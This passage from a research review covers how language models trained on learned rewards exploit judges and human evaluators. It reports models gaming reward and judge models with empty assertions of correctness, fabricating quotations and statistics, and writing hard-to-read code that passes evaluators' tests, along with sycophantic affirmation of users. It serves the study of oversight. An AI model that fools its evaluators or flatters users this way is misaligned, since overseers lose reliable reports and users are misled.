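An evaluator that differed only in its fine-tuning seed confirmed 89% of the gain, and one with different pretraining confirmed 76%. Even the lower figure may be too high, because all of these models were trained on the same human preferences. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the preference data don't determine how to score unusual answers, and that reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model tend to score them the same way. They also describe an earlier experiment in which researchers trained two reward models on separate parts of a dataset, one to guide training and the other to evaluate the result. The two had the same pretraining data, however, so the evaluation probably understated the problem.

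Averaging five reward models helped, and it helped more when their pretraining differed. When a single reward model picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, its choice beat the starting model's summary 85.3% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for an average over five fine-tuning seeds and 90.0% for an average over five pretraining seeds. The differences were larger under reinforcement learning with strong optimization pressure, as these scores for the assistant task with the smallest reward models show:

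| Source of the training signal | Strong penalty (0.1) | Weak penalty (0.025) |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 1.43 | −0.35 |
| Average over five fine-tuning seeds | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Average over five pretraining seeds | 1.51 | 1.22 |

The penalty holds a model near its starting point, so a weaker penalty means more pressure. The three signals were about equally good under light pressure, but only the most varied group still gave a useful signal under heavy pressure.

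Averaging reward models could not correct faults they all shared. On the assistant task, the share of answers written as lists rose to about half. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest run of text they shared with the original post. News summaries from models trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers.

Human raters may have caused only some of these faults. They preferred slightly longer summaries, and training greatly exaggerated that preference. But lists made up about 8% of both the answers they preferred and the answers they rejected. The bias toward lists seems to have arisen in the reward models, so held-out human evaluators might well have objected to the result.

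The scores in the second table come from a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data as the smaller models. Eisenstein and colleagues suspected that it shared some of the smaller models' errors, so they also used PaLM-2, a Google language model that had not been trained on those data, as an evaluator. By PaLM-2's ratings, quality deteriorated more as reinforcement learning moved the model being trained further from its starting point. The T5 evaluator had apparently overrated the results, although averaging helped according to both evaluators.

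### Checking the evaluators against an answer key

A larger model is a questionable stand-in for true quality because it has its own faults. Math problems avoid this difficulty because a program can check the final number. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school math problems. An evaluator model read each solution and answered the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward increased with the probability the evaluator gave to "yes".

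At first the model evaluated its own work. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost matching a model trained with the true answers. When training continued far beyond this point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model filled its solutions with stock claims that the answer was the only logical one, or simply repeated the answer again and again.

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the verdicts of a panel made up of the model itself and three fixed models from other developers (Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo). The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy collapsed as before. The model had learned to produce empty patterns of reasoning that most of the panel approved of. All four evaluators were used in training, so the experiment did not test whether a held-out fifth would also have accepted these solutions, though a trick that works on models from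 several developers has a good chance of working on another.

Giving the evaluator a small share of the correct answers helped more than using the panel. When the researchers provided answers for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable through the longer training. With 1%, accuracy fell only slightly.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) reports how the false positive rate changes in this kind of training. The table shows results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained separately against three judges from its own Qwen2.5 family. The first two measures come from 200 held-out problems, before training and after 150 steps. The last comes from solutions written for the training problems, before training and late in training.

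| Judge's parameters | Correct answers | Answers the judge accepts | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% | 56% → 98% |
| 3 billion | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% | 36% → 78% |
| 7 billion | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% | 22% → 54% |

The wrong answers that judges accepted were mostly fluent solutions with an ordinary slip. In one that the largest judge accepted, the model correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

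With all three judges, approval rose but correctness did not, so the strong form of the argument holds for this task. However, the conditions were extreme. The judge that measured approval had also supplied the reward, so the correlation between training rater and evaluator was 1. There was also little real progress to detect, since the same training with true answers as the reward raised accuracy by only about five percentage points. The model in Rentschler and Roberts's experiment had much more room to improve, and the evaluator's approval rose alongside a large real gain before it became misleading.

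Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a clearer failure of a held-out evaluator. They repeated the OpenAI design with newer models, using gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and training smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate it. Models trained against judges that gave a score immediately showed the familiar decline in gold score, while those trained against judges that first reasoned at length, imitating the gold judge's reasoning, reached very high gold scores.

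When the researchers read these models' answers, they recognized that the text misled the judge without doing what the user had asked. The same approach worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training and is the usual judge for Arena-Hard, a public benchmark. A model with only 8 billion parameters won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons against the benchmark's baseline and ranked above much stronger systems. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, which may partly explain why the approach worked on both.

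### How alike language models' mistakes are

Choosing an evaluator from another company may not avoid these failures, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong option. Across 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13%. Some overlap above chance is expected, since some wrong options are tempting to anyone, but the measured overlap is still large.

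Models from the same developer made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models. On Helm, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about 2 percentage points, and an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy raised it by more than 5. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement by almost 7 points, while the same increase in accuracy raised it by just over 1. Two strong models from different developers can therefore be less independent than they look. Kim and colleagues also used one model as a judge, grading other models against its answers. Models less accurate than the judge generally scored too high, because the judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake, while models more accurate than the judge scored too low.

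Measures of similarity have to allow for the fact that two good models agree often just by being right. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore used

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option, averaged over the questions. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracies. A similarity of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and higher values mean their mistakes overlap more.

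Nine judge models graded the written answers of 39 models to difficult questions, without an answer key. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher its grade, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation was deserved, since models similar to a good judge tend to be good themselves. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one case the bias reversed a ranking. A large Qwen model graded a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a large Llama model as 67% correct, but on the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

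Among 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. They did not establish why, and their grading results are also correlational. Another of their experiments counts against the idea that a trained model simply copies its rater's mistakes. They trained stronger "student" models on labels from weaker models that had specialized in the task. Before training, the students were on average 4.1 percentage points less accurate than the weaker models, but they finished 7.4 points above their own starting level. They gained most where their mistakes had differed from the weaker model's. However, the students were trained to reproduce labels, not to maximize a rater's score.

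Similar mistakes also limit how well a panel can choose between answers. Afrin and Shihab assembled four reward models from three families and measured quality with a judge from a fourth family, Llama. The panel's effective number of raters was about 1.5. When a single reward model chose the best of 32 answers, it overstated the winner's quality by 1.19 points for one answer-writing model and 1.27 for another. The panel reduced the overstatement to 0.80 and 0.69. The gap in quality between the chosen answer and the best available one shrank less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45.

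The figure of 1.5 depends on the Llama judge and could be too low or too high. As with any single anchor, the calculation counts the judge's own noise as shared error, which lowers the effective number. It also leaves out any error the judge shares with the panel, which raises the number.

Afrin and Shihab also used math problems, which avoid this difficulty because their answers are known. A model that was right only about 3% of the time wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 test problems. At least one solution was correct for about 37% of the problems, but a panel of five reward models chose a correct one for only 10%. On average, the panel beat single reward models by 2.8 percentage points. The researchers also tried more elaborate ways to combine the five scores, including weights based on how the errors correlated, but none chose reliably better answers than the plain average.

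## Experiments that check human evaluators against known answers

Experiments with simulated raters do not show how well real people would do in their place. Wen and colleagues tested real people on tasks with answer keys. They trained models on signals derived from human judgment, had newly recruited people judge the models' answers from before and after training, and checked those verdicts against the key. The human part of the study took about 150 hours.

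### Two tasks and three training signals

The first task was to answer questions about long passages from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, or a little under 4,000 words. For each question, the researchers kept the correct option and the most popular wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had established which option was correct.

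The second task was to write programs for problems from APPS, a collection of algorithmic puzzles. Each problem comes with an average of 34 tests, which run a program on sample inputs and check its output. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

The researchers used two small models, Llama-2-7B for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for the programs. They fine-tuned the models to imitate good answers, then used reinforcement learning to raise their scores on a training signal.

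The reading task used two reward models as signals, in separate runs. One was trained on the verdicts of people in an earlier study, who had judged answers and supporting arguments without a time limit. The other was trained on about 39,000 choices by Chatbot Arena voters, who had asked about whatever they liked.

The reward signal for programming used no ratings because no large enough collection existed. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests to check each program, so the researchers rewarded the model whenever its program passed the problem's two easiest tests.

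Wen and colleagues hired 35 people through the freelance platform Upwork to judge the reading answers. They were mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. For the programs, they hired 10 computer science or electronic engineering students who knew Python well. They had started with 45 people for the reading answers and 20 for the programs, and dropped those who did badly in a trial round, for instance by agreeing with whatever the model argued.

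The evaluators had three minutes for each reading question, with the passage on screen, and ten minutes for each program, with a tool for running their own tests. They did not know whether an answer came from before or after training, and nobody saw the same question twice. They earned $3 for a correct verdict on a reading question and $1.50 for a wrong one. For programs, pay ranged from $1 for a confident wrong verdict to $9 for a confident correct one.

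In the reading task, the training raters and the held-out evaluators came from different rater pools, so any weakness they shared was not specific to one platform. In the programming task, the training signal resembled the evaluators much more closely, because the researchers had modeled it on the evaluators' habits. Its verdicts correlated with theirs at 0.59, almost as closely as the evaluators' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63), so training against it was, in effect, training against another evaluator. The evaluators' verdicts correlated with true correctness at only 0.49.

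### Approval rose while correctness stayed flat

Training made evaluators more likely to approve of the answers in all three setups, but barely changed how many answers were correct. The evaluators also made more mistakes:

| Training signal | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate | Evaluators whose error rate rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier study's verdicts (reading) | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 71% |
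| Chatbot Arena choices (reading) | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 76% |
| Two easiest tests (programming) | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 90% |

The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they compare like with like.

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing at random between the two options, though the scoring partly explains it. Evaluators could say they were unsure, and the researchers counted that as rejecting the answer, so an unsure verdict on a correct answer was an error.

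The first two columns of figures reveal which answers gained the extra approval. Approval counts the right and wrong answers that evaluators accepted. The error rate counts the wrong answers they accepted and the right ones they rejected. If the share of right answers stays the same, then, as shares of all answers,

change in wrong answers accepted = (change in approval + change in error rate) / 2
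change in right answers accepted = (change in approval − change in error rate) / 2

For the programs, approval rose by about 14 points, and essentially all of the increase went to programs that did not work. After the model was trained on Arena choices, evaluators accepted 8.4 points more wrong answers and 1.0 point more right ones. After it was trained on the earlier study's verdicts, they accepted 10.8 points more wrong answers and 4.8 points fewer right ones. These results fit the strong form of the argument, since the rise in approval gave no information about correctness.

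Wen and colleagues checked whether a few gullible people or reduced effort could explain the result, and found evidence against both. Most evaluators got worse in each setup, and the average increase in errors was statistically significant, though barely so for the programs (p = 0.049, from ten students). Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the model was trained. On the trained model's programs, they spent slightly longer than before training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, and more varied ones.

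### How the wrong answers convinced people

Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers often had obvious flaws. It might begin by defending option A and end up defending B, or support its choice with an irrelevant quotation. After training, these arguments were more consistent and their fallacies were harder to spot.

The model invented evidence both before and after training, but its inventions were more convincing after training. On a question about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals, the trained model chose the wrong option and supported it with what looked like extracts from the passage, including precise figures for the economic benefits to Britain, the US and Australia. An evaluator agreed, explaining that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." The passage was on the same screen, but most adults would need about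 15 minutes to read one of average length. Sometimes the model quoted real text selectively, which could convince even an evaluator who looked up the quotation.

The evaluators' usual shortcuts failed on the trained model's programs. Evaluators tended to look first for code likely to crash on unusual inputs, such as a line that might read past the end of a list, but the trained model wrote fewer such lines. It also used fewer separate functions and more tangled loops and conditions, which made the logic hard to follow. Evaluators then fell back on running tests. Wrong programs from before training typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while those from after training could pass all three to five tests the evaluator wrote.

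In one case, the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the problem's official tests and the trained model's program passed 26.8%. The evaluator rejected the untrained model's program because its clear layout made the mistake easy to find. The trained model's program was hard to read and passed every test the evaluator tried.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity, but it did little better than guessing. A similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

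### Training on the answer key

Wen and colleagues also tested whether any reinforcement learning on these tasks would have made the evaluators less accurate. They repeated the training with true correctness as the reward and had people judge the results on 160 of the original 250 questions. The answers became more accurate, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had under the other reward signals. Flaws in those signals therefore seem to be the main reason the evaluators became less accurate.

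Approval rose only slightly or even fell, so the evaluators largely missed a real improvement. The reason is fairly clear for the reading task. The reward depended only on which option the model picked, so training did not improve its arguments, and many evaluators read an unconvincing argument for the right answer and said they were unsure. On the programs, evaluators became more confident and their confidence matched the facts better.

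The models trained on signals derived from human judgment did not become more accurate, yet they gained more approval than the models that did. A developer who used approval to choose between the two kinds of training would have chosen the wrong one.

### An objection to the reading experiment

A later critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in how Wen and colleagues trained the reading model. The original code cut each passage off after roughly the first 480 tokens before showing it to the model. When the critics had GPT-4o assess the shortened passages, it rated 86–88% of them as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passages. Because the reading model usually could not work out the answer and the reward models could not check it, the reading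 model could raise its score only by arguing more plausibly.

Chandna and colleagues ran the code with the Arena-based reward model and reproduced the original pattern, in which reward rose while accuracy slipped. They found that the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. They then gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose.

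To isolate the effect of the full passages, they kept the new model and prompt but went back to the incomplete passages. Accuracy ended up not much better than chance, so the full passages were responsible for most of the improvement. However, reward hacking, which they defined as accuracy falling while the reward rose, did not occur even with the text missing. This undercuts their claim that the missing text fully explains the reward hacking in the original run. For held-out evaluation, it matters less whether accuracy falls or stays flat, because rising approval is misleading either way.

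According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they limited the information by design, since real evaluators often can't check everything. The first author added that the human judges in the earlier study had not seen the whole story. Chandna and colleagues respond that those judges had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations, and that the original paper never mentions the shortened passages. The critics are persuasive on this point, because a developer who wants a model to answer questions about a document will normally let it read the document. The reading experiment therefore provides little evidence about how often ordinary training teaches a model to mislead.

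One of the original results does not fit the critique well. Training on the answer key made the reading model more accurate. If that run used the same shortened passages, the model could still learn something about the right answers when it was rewarded for giving them.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so their critique does not overturn its results either. The evaluators could read the whole passage, which neither the model nor its reward model could, and they still accepted about two-thirds of the trained model's wrong answers. The experiment is therefore still good evidence for the narrower claim that once a model has learned to argue persuasively for wrong answers, new people with a few minutes each will often fail to notice, even when they have the source.

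The programming experiment has milder versions of the same faults. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and it limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not run a corrected version. The main reason for caution is that the training signal rewarded programs for passing about as many simple tests as an evaluator would write. The experiment therefore shows what happens when the training signal and the evaluators miss nearly the same errors, but it cannot show how often they do so in practice.

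It is also unclear how far either result extends to stronger models. The corrected run suggests that a model that can solve the task can earn its reward by answering correctly. On tasks a model cannot solve, greater fluency may only make its wrong answers more convincing. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limits or the evaluators' expertise, so their false positive rates describe capable evaluators working under time pressure.

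### Confident answers

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training changed many features of the answers at once. Other researchers have varied one feature at a time, which makes it easier to see which features people respond to.

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied confidence, but first measured how much factual accuracy affects the single overall score people give an answer. One group of crowd workers rated 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5, and a separate group marked ten kinds of error in the same texts. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score the most. Factual errors and misstatements of the material in the request lowered it much less.

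Careless work doesn't explain this. As a check, the researchers sometimes showed an answer to a different request, and workers correctly scored it lower more than 97% of the time. But workers also marked these answers as less factual, although answering the wrong request doesn't make a statement false. A bad overall impression seems to have affected their judgment of the facts.

For the main experiment, the researchers gave the models a hidden instruction to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and another pair of instructions varied the complexity of the language. This produced 1,500 answers. One group of workers scored their quality, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex they were. The researchers also marked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rate.

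Crowd workers missed factual errors in every type of answer, but they missed more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. With this bias, ranking the two types by the workers' counts would have put the less accurate ordinary answers first.

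Those workers had been asked specifically about factual errors, so replacing a vague question about quality with a precise one isn't enough. People who scored overall quality also tended to give more assertive answers higher scores, with a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and quality. The correlation doesn't show which caused which, since good answers may also sound more assured.

Complex language did not appear to make workers overlook factual errors. Workers reported about the same rate of errors however complex the wording was, although the researchers found fewer errors in the complex answers.

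One weakness of the expert marks is that the people who made them also proposed the hypothesis, and Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that the marks are not strictly unbiased. The comparisons above also leave out refusals, and the instruction to be cautious raised their share from 3.5% to 24%.

The experiments offer only preliminary evidence that training on human preferences makes models more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of rated quality, but the two models differ in many other ways. Command did achieve good ratings with a humbler tone, which shows that quality and assertiveness don't always go together.

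### Long explanations

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024), later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025), tested the effects of explanation length as well as confidence. Its 301 participants, all recruited in the US through the crowd-work platform Prolific, read each question with an AI model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

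The researchers used a statistic called AUC to measure how well people told right answers from wrong ones. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the models' ordinary explanations, people scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so they contained information about the models' mistakes that the explanations did not convey.

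A second experiment kept each answer the same and varied only the confidence expressed in the explanation (low, medium or high) and its length (long, short or no explanation). Long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34.

People trusted identical answers more when they came with a long explanation than with a short one, and more with a short one than with none. The extra text did not help them judge the answers. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical analysis gave moderate evidence of no effect.

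The wording also had a strong effect on trust. People trusted answers most with "I am sure", less with "I am somewhat sure", and least with "I am not sure". To simulate a system whose wording matched its internal confidence, the researchers kept only the estimates people had made when the two happened to match. In those cases, people's trust followed the models' accuracy more closely, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

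Trusting confident wording is therefore an error only when the wording no longer reflects accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training on human preferences may make models' explanations overconfident. Another possible reason they give is that once a model has committed to an answer, it may simply continue with text that fits it.

These participants knew little about the exam subjects. When answering the multiple-choice questions themselves, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model was right in 39%. People who know the subject might rely less on length, but participants who rated themselves as more knowledgeable were not clearly better at spotting the models' mistakes.

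### Biases that people do not share with reward models

The studies so far concern human weaknesses. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured how much reward models' preferences overlap with people's.

The researchers had GPT-4o write pairs of answers to questions, intended to differ in only one respect. One answer in each pair was longer, formatted as a list, heavier in jargon, more agreeable to the user, or vaguer. Because rewriting can introduce other changes, they compared two rewritten answers instead of a rewritten answer and an original. For each of the five features, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of four publicly available reward models. Crowd workers from Prolific judged the pairs for every feature except vagueness, which the researchers judged themselves because it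 required specialist knowledge.

The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. They also relied much more on the five features than people did. On average, the presence of a feature had a correlation of +0.36 with one strong reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's, a mild preference against the features.

The overlap varied a great deal between features:

| Feature | Reward models prefer the version with more of it | People prefer it |
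|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| List format | 89.5% | about the same |

The 39.4% figure probably exaggerates the reward models' faults, because the human majorities were often narrow. The published agreement rates imply that all three people agreed on only about one in six of the length pairs. Three people tossing coins would agree on one in four, although people in the study could also declare a tie, which makes full agreement rarer. Another three people might well have reversed such narrow majorities, so some of the disagreement with the reward models is noise. Averages over many pairs are more reliable, and for length and jargon the average gap between people and reward models is large.

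Suppose a developer trains an AI system with one of these reward models, and its answers fill up with padding and jargon. Held-out evaluators who don't share this bias and prefer the plainer version at least two-thirds of the time will report that the answers have got worse.

This dislike of length seems to contradict Steyvers and colleagues' finding that participants trusted longer explanations more. The tasks may explain the difference. Bharadwaj's participants saw two versions of the same answer side by side, which makes padding easy to recognize, and said which they preferred. Steyvers's participants saw one explanation at a time and had to guess whether an answer they couldn't check was correct, so length was one of the few clues they had. If this is right, the same people could penalize length in one evaluation and reward it in another. Neither study used answers that were longer because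 they had more content. The voting records of public leaderboards are better evidence about those.

The other experiments show a similar division. Hosking's workers reliably noticed refusals and misplaced answers, and Wen's evaluators noticed arguments that contradicted themselves. People missed false statements made in a confident tone, invented quotations, and programs that failed only on difficult inputs, all of which take time or knowledge to check. Held-out evaluators are therefore most useful for catching faults that are visible in the answer itself.

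Held-out evaluators would not object to a reward model's preference for lists. People and reward models preferred lists about equally often and disagreed on only 12.6% of the pairs. The preference was already present in the reward models' training data, where raters had chosen the list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two answers was a list. The study can't establish whether this is a shared error, because it had no answer key and a list may really be easier to use. Some raters also showed no such preference. Those in the Google experiments on reward-model ensembles had chosen and rejected lists equally often.

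Once people have exposed a bias, developers can try to train it out. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training examples in which a plain answer beat a deliberately padded, vague or jargon-filled one. The reward models' average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on a general benchmark hardly changed. Disagreement fell for vagueness, jargon and, to a small extent, length. It rose slightly for lists and agreeable answers, which the reward models had not been favoring more than people did.

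A developer who replaces held-out human evaluators with a language model loses some of this protection. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. The models chose the more agreeable answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs, while people chose it about half the time.

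## Whether different groups of people prefer agreeable answers

In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, people chose the more agreeable of two answers only about half the time, but they were judging answers to someone else's question. Chatbot users usually judge answers to their own questions, often about their own plans, opinions and quarrels. Shapira and colleagues conjectured that this strengthens the preference for agreeable answers. If they are right, a developer who trains on users' ratings can't avoid the bias by recruiting evaluators from another platform or country who also judge answers about themselves.

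In an early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2024), Anthropic researchers concluded that sycophancy is common among AI assistants and "likely driven in part by human preference judgments favoring sycophantic responses" (reported in Fortune, 2026). Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that this early work mostly tested whether a model would agree with a user's claim when the right answer was known. Later researchers turned to advice and opinion, where agreement is harder to mark as wrong and people have more reason to want it.

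### Advice about personal conflicts

The most detailed evidence comes from three experiments in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The researchers registered their analysis plans in advance and recruited 2,405 English speakers in the US.

Two of the experiments used written dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in an earlier version of the article that they chose four posts where the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants imagined being the poster, without knowing the forum's verdict. Each read either GPT-4o's original reply or a version that GPT-4o had rewritten in the same style to give the forum's verdict and arguments.

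In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds of live chat. The model had one of two hidden instructions: to treat the person's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, or to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. With the first instruction, it endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial chatbots do.

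The table gives the estimated effect of a sycophantic reply compared with a critical one, in points on seven-point scales.

| Participants' rating | Written dilemmas, varied tone | Written dilemmas, varied source | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
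| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Sycophantic replies scored about 9 to 15% higher for quality. Willingness to return rose by about 13% in the first written experiment and in the live chat. Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. Among those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one.

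The preference is consistent but moderate. Based on the published margin of error for the live chat, the 0.46-point difference is about a third of a standard deviation. If ratings are roughly normal, a randomly chosen participant from the sycophantic group would rate the chatbot higher than one from the critical group about 59% of the time. The percentages also imply that the critical chatbot still averaged about 5 out of 7 for quality, even though it had instructions to condemn whatever people had done. Even a moderate preference can distort an evaluation if training makes affirming replies more common.

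### Whether personal traits change the preference

Cheng and colleagues recorded participants' age, gender, race and personality, as well as their attitudes to AI, knowledge of it and use of it. Some of these traits, including gender and AI use, were associated with higher or lower ratings overall. These differences cancel when the same people score both models, because they shift both scores equally. A trait would matter more if it changed the gap between ratings of sycophantic and critical replies, but the researchers found none that did so significantly.

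This evidence is weaker than it may sound. In the live chat, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on quality was 0.27 to 0.66. If the researchers split the participants into two equal groups, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 0.4 points, twice the margin on the overall effect. If one group favored sycophantic replies by 0.65 points and the other by 0.30, the researchers would probably miss the difference. They would be much less likely to miss a large group with the opposite preference.

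Two attitudes did affect how strongly a sycophantic reply convinced people that they were in the right. The effect was stronger among people with a positive attitude to AI in one written experiment, and among people who saw the adviser as objective in the other. An evaluation panel full of AI enthusiasts might therefore be easier to persuade than a more skeptical one, even if both panels like agreeable answers equally.

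In the second written experiment, AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI system. The human label raised quality ratings by 0.64 points, while agreement raised them by 0.90. Participants trusted replies labeled as AI less, but those replies influenced their judgment of the dispute just as much.

Friendliness was also not the main reason people preferred agreeable answers. In the first written experiment, Cheng and colleagues gave some replies a warm, informal tone and others a neutral, machine-like one. Tone had no significant effect on quality ratings or on willingness to return.

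### The same conduct seen from outside

The forum's readers, who had no part in the disputes, judged the posters to be in the wrong. Participants who imagined being the poster gave higher ratings to replies that contradicted that judgment.

Another of Cheng and colleagues' results makes it less likely that a difference between Reddit users and paid participants explains this. They tested 11 AI models on 2,000 posts whose posters the forum had condemned, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. When they replaced the forum's verdicts with judgments from online crowd workers, they still found that models affirm people too readily. So crowd workers can judge other people's behavior fairly strictly, while people recruited from a crowd-work platform prefer the lenient reply when the behavior is supposed to be their own. The evaluator's personal stake in the answer may matter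 more than which group the evaluator comes from.

The experiments do not isolate the effect of having a stake in the dispute. The forum's readers decided who was at fault and the participants rated a reply, so the two groups answered different questions. The four posts may also have been less clear-cut than most, since the researchers picked disputes on which GPT-4o disagreed with the forum. A direct test would split one pool of people into two groups and have one rate the replies as the person in the dispute and the other rate the same replies as onlookers.

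People who imagined themselves as the poster could still see themselves as at fault. Judging from the published figures for the first written experiment, participants who read a critical reply rated themselves at about 3.3 on the seven-point scale of being in the right, slightly on the "wrong" side of the middle. Those who read a sycophantic reply rated themselves at about 5.3, so much of the difference came from the reply. An evaluator who reads a persuasive answer before forming an opinion may use that answer as the standard for judging its quality.

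The live chat is harder to interpret because nobody outside the conflict had established who was at fault. Some participants had presumably behaved well, so a chatbot that condemned them was giving bad advice and they were right to rate it lower. Participants also knew things about the conflict that no onlooker could know. The live chat therefore shows what users reward when they talk about their own lives, but not how much of that reward is an error.

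### Political opinions and emotional support

People also favor agreement when the subject is politics. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 participants, covering four political topics and four language models. Participants preferred chatbots that validated their beliefs to ones that challenged them, and chose the validating ones when they could. Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made their attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with a disagreeable one had the opposite effect.

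Participants in these experiments considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. A developer who tried to catch sycophancy by asking evaluators to rate bias could therefore end up rewarding it. Cheng and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem. Their participants used words such as "objective" and "fair" about as often in written comments on the sycophantic chatbot as in those on the critical one.

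Rathje and colleagues also separated two behaviors of a sycophantic chatbot, validating the user and presenting facts that favor the user's side. Validation accounted for the increase in enjoyment, and the one-sided facts accounted for the more extreme attitudes. Enjoyment is therefore a poor guide to how much a conversation has misled someone. Enjoyment ratings would favor a warm, balanced chatbot over a cool, one-sided one, but only because of its warmth.

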